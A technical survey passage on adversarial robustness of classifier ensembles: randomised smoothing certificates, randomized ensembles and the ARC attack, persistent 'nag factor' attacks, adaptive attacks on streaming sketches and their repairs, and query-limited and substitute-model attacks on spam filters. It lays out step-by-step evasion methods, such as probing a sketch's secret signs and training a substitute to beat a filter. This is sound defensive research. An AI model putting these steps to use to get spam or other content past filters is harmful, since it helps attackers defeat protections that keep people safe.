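Randomised smoothing gives certificates for models that are too large to check exactly. It adds random noise to an input many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common label. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most common labels under normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019, no change with an L2 size below

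(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, this radius is 0.64. The owner has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

Abernethy and colleagues boosted five smoothed networks and compared them with a single larger one. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble correctly classified and certified 73.7 percent of images at a radius of 0.25, compared with 73 percent for the single network, and 39.1 percent at a radius of 1, compared with 38. Across all the radii they tested on two data sets, their better ensemble ranged from 0.6 points worse than the single network to 2.1 points better. Boosting again saved training time but added little robustness, so most of the protection came from the noise used in smoothing.

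### An attacker who goes beyond the limits

These guarantees apply only to edits in U(x), and a real attacker may find edits outside that set. In adversarial boosting, for example, protecting trees against changes to a few pixels made them easier to evade with small changes to every pixel.

Calzavara and his co-authors tested a mild form of this problem by training forests for small budgets and attacking them with the largest budget. Treant's forests did almost as well as those trained for that budget. But the attacker still followed the same list of rules, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a borrower could falsify a feature that the rules treat as fixed.

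Making U(x) as large as possible doesn't solve this. If a spammer can change enough words, a spam email and a legitimate one can turn into the same message. The column player can then put half its weight on that message labeled as spam and half on the same message labeled as legitimate. Every rule is wrong on exactly half the weight, so no rule has an edge and no vote can classify both copies correctly. Larger sets reduce accuracy even before they overlap. In the smoothing experiments on CIFAR-10, increasing the radius from 0.25 to 2.25 reduced the ensemble's certified accuracy from 73.7 to 16.8 percent.

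Many attackers, however, face limits that someone can write down. A bank can check a repayment history with other lenders, and an engineer may know how many sensors are likely to fail at once. The theory works for any set U(x) of altered inputs, including one that combines several kinds of edit. For such problems, a certificate is much stronger evidence than a list of failed attacks. The rules for what an attacker can change still have to be right, and Calzavara and his co-authors chose theirs after studying which features mattered in the data, not by observing real applicants.

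Spam is harder to describe this way, because a spammer can word the same offer in countless ways or start advertising something new. Even a correct list of edits to mail from P wouldn't cover a new kind of message. Reward models are harder still, because a language model in training writes new answers instead of editing existing ones, so there is no original answer whose versions a developer could list.

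## Does random or secret choice of members help?

When nobody can list the edits an attacker might make, the owner can try to make the ensemble harder to study. A fixed vote always classifies the same message the same way, so a spammer can test edits until one works and then reuse it. If the owner draws one filter at random for each message, the spammer must choose an edit without knowing which filter will classify the message.

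### Two filters and two edits

Suppose filter A relies on one phrase and filter B on another, and the spammer can remove only one of them.

| | First phrase removed | Second phrase removed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | misses the spam | catches it |
| Filter B | catches it | misses the spam |

If the owner always uses A, the spammer removes the first phrase and all the spam gets through. The same happens with B when the spammer removes the second phrase. If the owner instead picks A with probability p and B otherwise, removing the first phrase works with probability p and removing the second works with probability 1 − p. The spammer chooses the removal that is more likely to work, so the owner does best with p = ½, which lets half of the spam through.

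If both filters rely on "buy now", one edit fools both. All of the spam then gets through, whatever the value of p.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, measure this difference with a "matching penny gap", named after a coin game with the same structure. For a given input, the gap is the probability of drawing a member that some permitted edit can fool, minus the highest probability that any single edit fools the member drawn. With an even draw, it is 1 − ½ = ½ in the first case and 1 − 1 = 0 in the second. They prove that

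error of the random ensemble under attack = average error of its members under attack − average gap.

The gap appears because an attacker who knows which member will evaluate the input can choose the best edit against that member, while an attacker who doesn't know which member will be drawn has to use one edit against all of them.

Any positive gap makes the random ensemble better than its average member, but the owner could use the best member instead. Randomising therefore helps only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the average member's error and the best member's. In one example, every linear classifier has an error of at least 1/3 under attack, but choosing between two of the best with equal probability reduces the error to 1/4.

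### A reported gain that disappeared

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues considered an attacker who incurs a small penalty for each input changed. They proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better against this attacker. In their proof, they mix the fixed classifier with a second one that is the best response to the optimal attack on the first.

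They then built such a pair of neural networks for photographs. They trained the first network on attacked images and the second, in the ordinary way, on images altered to fool the first. The second network classified 20 percent of inputs. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031, they reported a robust accuracy of 55 percent for the pair and 42 percent for a single network trained on attacked images.

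Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the attack in this test was too weak. It ran PGD on the networks' average loss, which can move an input in a direction that fools neither network. Suppose an attacker can move an input by a distance of 1. One classifier errs once the input has moved 0.9 to the right, and the other once it has moved 0.9 upwards. The average gradient points diagonally, so the attack moves the input 0.71 to the right and 0.71 upwards, and both classifiers are still correct. Moving it straight to the right would have fooled the first classifier, and so succeeded half the time. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already warned that attacking an average can be arbitrarily ineffective.

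Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, goes through the networks one at a time, starting with the most probable. It adjusts the change to fool each network, and keeps the adjustment unless doing so raises the ensemble's expected accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained new pairs by Pinot's method and compared the two attacks. The table shows robust accuracy with changes of up to 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

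| Data | One attack-trained network | Random pair, PGD on the average loss | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Under ARC, the pair was less robust than the single network on all four data sets. A second ensemble drew at random from three networks trained with DVERGE, the method that gives members different weaknesses. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 43.4 percent under PGD but 14.9 percent under ARC.

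A simple calculation also suggests that the original 55 percent is too high. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, note that Pinot's method produces a second network that an attacker can fool on every image. Suppose the attacker targets the first network on the 58 percent of images where it can be fooled, succeeding with probability 0.8, and targets the second network on the other 42 percent, succeeding with probability 0.2. The pair's error is then at least 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.55, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 45 percent.

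### When is a pair worth mixing?

The 2023 paper also gives the best draw for any two classifiers. Let η₁ and η₂ be their errors under attack, and let q be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either one, but not both with the same edit. If q is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂, an even draw is best and its error is

(η₁ + η₂ − q)/2.

Otherwise, the owner should always use the better classifier. With errors of 30 and 40 percent and q = 20 percent, an even draw has an error of 25 percent. If the second classifier's error were 55 percent, an even draw would have an error of 32.5 percent, which is worse than using the first alone. An uneven draw, such as 90 to 10, is never better than both the even draw and the better classifier alone, because the error changes linearly on either side of the even draw.

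Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design a boosting method, BARRE. Like margin boosting, it trains networks in sequence, but it trains them against attacks on the random ensemble and updates the probability of drawing each network as it goes. With five small networks on CIFAR-10, BARRE reached 47.4 percent robust accuracy under ARC, compared with 42.0 percent for one network. A random draw from five networks trained separately on attacked images reached 45.8 percent, so most of the gain didn't depend on BARRE.

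The error under attack could in theory fall to 1/M of each member's error if all M members are equally robust. With five networks as robust as the first one here, the error would be about 12 percent, far below BARRE's 53 percent. Attacks on one network usually transfer to the others, which keeps q small.

Random choice had a clearer advantage in the amount of computation needed. Four BARRE networks had a robust accuracy of 46.4 percent, and four margin-boosted networks with averaged outputs had 46.3 percent. BARRE runs only one randomly chosen network per image, so it needed a quarter of the computation.

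### Replacing the draw with a vote

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) prove that with two labels, a fixed vote can always do at least as well as a random draw.

1. Let h(x) be the probability that the member drawn calls message x spam. The owner can produce the same probability by drawing a threshold between 0 and 1 at random and calling x spam if h(x) exceeds it.
2. The best edit to a spam message makes h(x) as low as possible, and this edit is best against every threshold at once. For a legitimate message, the attacker makes h(x) as high as possible.
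3. The random ensemble's error is therefore the average error over all thresholds, and at least one threshold does no worse than the average. Each threshold gives a fixed weighted vote.

In the two-filter game, a voting threshold below ½ blocks a message if either filter flags it, which catches all the edited spam. A threshold above ½ blocks a message only if both filters flag it, which catches none. The average of these two catch rates is one half, the same as the rate from choosing a filter at random. The theorem also counts false alarms as errors, so a different voting threshold may be best on some mail.

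The theorem doesn't extend to three or more labels. Suppose there are three equally common images, of a cat, a dog and a fox. An attacker can alter any two of them into the same picture, but not all three. A fixed classifier can give each shared picture only one label, so it can be robust on at most one of the three images, and its error is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels for each shared picture has an error of 1/2. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs several distributions where randomising significantly lowers the best achievable error, and identifies three conditions the data must meet for this to happen.

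### Attackers who can try again

All these results measure the average error on one attempt, but a spammer may need only one message to get through. A fixed filter that catches an edited message once will catch it every time, but a randomized filter may let it through on a later attempt. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability ½, sending the message five times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (½)⁵, or about 97 percent.

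In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "nag factor". They compared randomised smoothing, which votes over noisy copies of an image, with a version that reuses the same noise for every prediction. When an attacker could resubmit the same image, the random version was less robust at every number of copies they tried. Against ordinary attacks, the two versions were about equally robust with five or more copies.

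Fresh randomness mattered more for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. Its robust accuracy was 88 percent with fresh noise and 67 percent with one fixed pattern. Alternating between two fixed patterns gave 83 percent, and three patterns did as well as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from removing the noise, but the randomness also helped, since the fixed version was easier to attack.

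The owner can use a secret formula to choose the filter from the message's text, so that an exact repeat always gets the same filter. But a sender could still get another draw by changing a comma.

Random choice is more useful when each attempt is expensive. If a delivered message is worth 3 and an edit costs 2, evading a known filter is worthwhile. If the filter is instead drawn with equal probability from A and B, and the edit evades only one of them, the expected value falls to 1.5, which is less than the edit costs. Geary and Gouk study this kind of deterrence when people know the probabilities but not which classifier will judge them. In their setting, the best random classifier is never worse than the best fixed one, because always choosing the same classifier is one of the options.

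### How answers reveal hidden randomness

An algorithm's answers can also reveal its hidden randomness. The theory is clearest for algorithms that summarise a data stream in a small memory. For example, a network operator can check whether a few addresses hold most of the open connections by squaring the number of connections from each address and adding up the results. For 100 connections, the total is 100 if they all come from different addresses and 10,000 if they all come from one.

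A standard algorithm estimates this sum without storing a count for each address. It gives every address a secret random sign, +1 or −1, and keeps a running total. When an address opens a connection, the algorithm adds that address's sign to the total, and when the connection closes, it subtracts the sign. The square of the total equals the true sum on average, because the products of different addresses' signs average to zero. Averaging the squares of 33 such totals, each with its own signs, gives an estimate that is off by more than 50 percent with probability below ¼.

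We call this set of 33 totals a copy. The median of nine independent copies can be off by more than 50 percent only if at least five of the copies are, and the probability of that is below 5 percent. With 148 copies, the probability of an error that large falls below one in 100 million. The probability of any bad answer in a million questions is then below 1 percent, as long as the questioner fixes the sequence of connections in advance.

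Someone who chooses connections after reading the answers can defeat the nine copies as follows.

1. Open one connection from address A and one from another address, B. The true value is 2. The square of each total is 4 if the two signs match and 0 if they don't.
2. Read the answer. If it is above 2, then in most copies, most of B's signs match A's.
3. Close B's connection and repeat the test with about 20,000 other addresses. Keep the roughly 10,000 that gave an answer above 2.
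4. Open one connection from each of these. The true value is 10,000, but the signs in each total now lean slightly the same way as A's. A typical total is about 380 away from zero instead of about 100, and the algorithm's answer is about 156,000.

The median doesn't help because nearly all the copies are wrong in the same direction. Adding copies makes each answer less informative, but the number of addresses the attack needs grows only in proportion to the number of copies. For questions fixed in advance, the chance of error falls exponentially as copies are added.

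### Retiring copies and adding noise

*A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (2020) solves this problem by retiring each copy after revealing its answer, a method called sketch switching.

1. Run several copies on the same stream, but consult only one of them, the active copy.
2. Keep repeating the last published answer as long as it is close enough to the active copy's estimate.
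3. When it is no longer close enough, publish the active copy's estimate, retire that copy and activate the next.

Until the algorithm publishes a copy's estimate, the questioner keeps receiving the previous answer. Nothing they send in that time can therefore depend on the copy's signs, so the usual guarantee applies. They can ask any number of questions, but each significant change in the answer uses up a copy.

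The number of copies needed depends on the flip number, which is how many times the true value can change by more than a set percentage. If connections never close, a million of them can raise the sum of squares from 1 to at most 10¹², so the sum can grow by 10 percent only about 290 times. The version in *Lₚ Sampling in Distributed Data Streams with Applications to Adversarial Robustness* (2025) counts changes of an eighth of the permitted error, so it needs about 2,200 copies for a permitted error of 10 percent. When connections can also close, the flip number can be much larger. The attack above moves the true value from 1 to 2 and back for every address, so testing 20,000 addresses would use up about 40,000 copies.

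*Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (2020) keeps all the copies in use and hides their randomness with noise. Differential privacy usually protects people's records in a database by limiting how much any one record can affect the output. In this algorithm, each copy's random signs are treated as a record. The algorithm publishes a noisy median of the copies' answers, so replacing one copy would barely change the probability of any published answer. The questioner therefore learns little about any one copy, and most copies stay accurate on whatever the questioner sends next.

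Some information still leaks with each new answer, but the noise needed to hide it grows only with the square root of the number of changes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, λ changes therefore require about √λ copies instead of λ. A million changes would need on the order of a thousand copies, though constants and logarithmic factors can make the actual number much larger. *A Framework for Adversarial Streaming via Differential Privacy and Difference Estimators* (Attias, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) combines this method with another repair to get the advantages of both.

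Neither repair transfers easily to spam filters. The theory requires each copy to be accurate with high probability on any sequence fixed in advance, and the copies meet this requirement because their signs are independent of the data. But filters trained on the same mail can all miss the same message, however little their answers reveal. The correct answer can also change from one message to the next, so retiring a member after each change would soon use up the ensemble.

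### Secrecy and query limits

If the owner keeps the members secret, an attacker has to learn about them by sending messages. Limiting the number of messages slows this down, and choosing a member at random to judge each message slows it further. If each message is equally likely to go to either of two filters, an edit that fools only one of them passes five times in a row with probability 1/32, or about 3 percent. The attacker therefore needs about five attempts per edit to be fairly sure that it fools both filters.

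Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues tested an ensemble that uses a random subset of its members for each input. An attack succeeded on 32.5 percent of inputs, compared with 35.6 percent when the same ensemble didn't choose members at random. The attack needed more queries than against a single model on 78.1 percent of inputs with random choice, and on 65.5 percent without it. These results come from 600 artificial data points and an attack that wasn't designed to handle random answers.

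An attacker who expects randomness can send each input several times and average the results. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 with up to 10 queries per step. The attack succeeded almost 80 percent of the time against one earlier randomised defence and about 70 percent against two others. It succeeded less often against the paper's own defence, which multiplies the model's scores by a random factor. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested an ensemble that combines predictions from randomly altered views of an image. The ensemble had only a small advantage over the unprotected model when the attacker knew the defence and averaged over eight sets of views. Its advantage was far larger against transferred attacks.

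*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) similarly found that randomness in image classifiers helped against attackers with limited knowledge, but couldn't stop one who knew the model's parameters and the defence.

Secrecy gives less protection if the attacker builds a substitute model.

1. Send a varied set of messages and record which ones the filter blocks.
2. Train a model on these messages and answers.
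3. Search for edits that fool this model, which requires no further queries to the real filter.
4. Send the most promising edits to the real filter.

A query limit then restricts only the first and last steps. If each account can send 20 messages a day, a spammer with 500 accounts can collect 10,000 labelled examples daily. An attacker may also train the substitute on public data without querying the filter. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes how an attacker can reverse-engineer a majority vote by probing it and piecing together what members trained on different features have learned. The resulting inputs closely resemble legitimate ones.

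The substitute can work without identifying the actual members. An owner who secretly uses five of ten filters can choose from 252 combinations, but an edit that fools all ten filters works against every combination. Secrecy therefore helps most when the members have few errors in common.

Regularly replacing the members makes the answers the attacker has already collected less useful, much as retiring a model does in a data stream. But edits designed against an old substitute model may still fool new members trained on the same mail and features.
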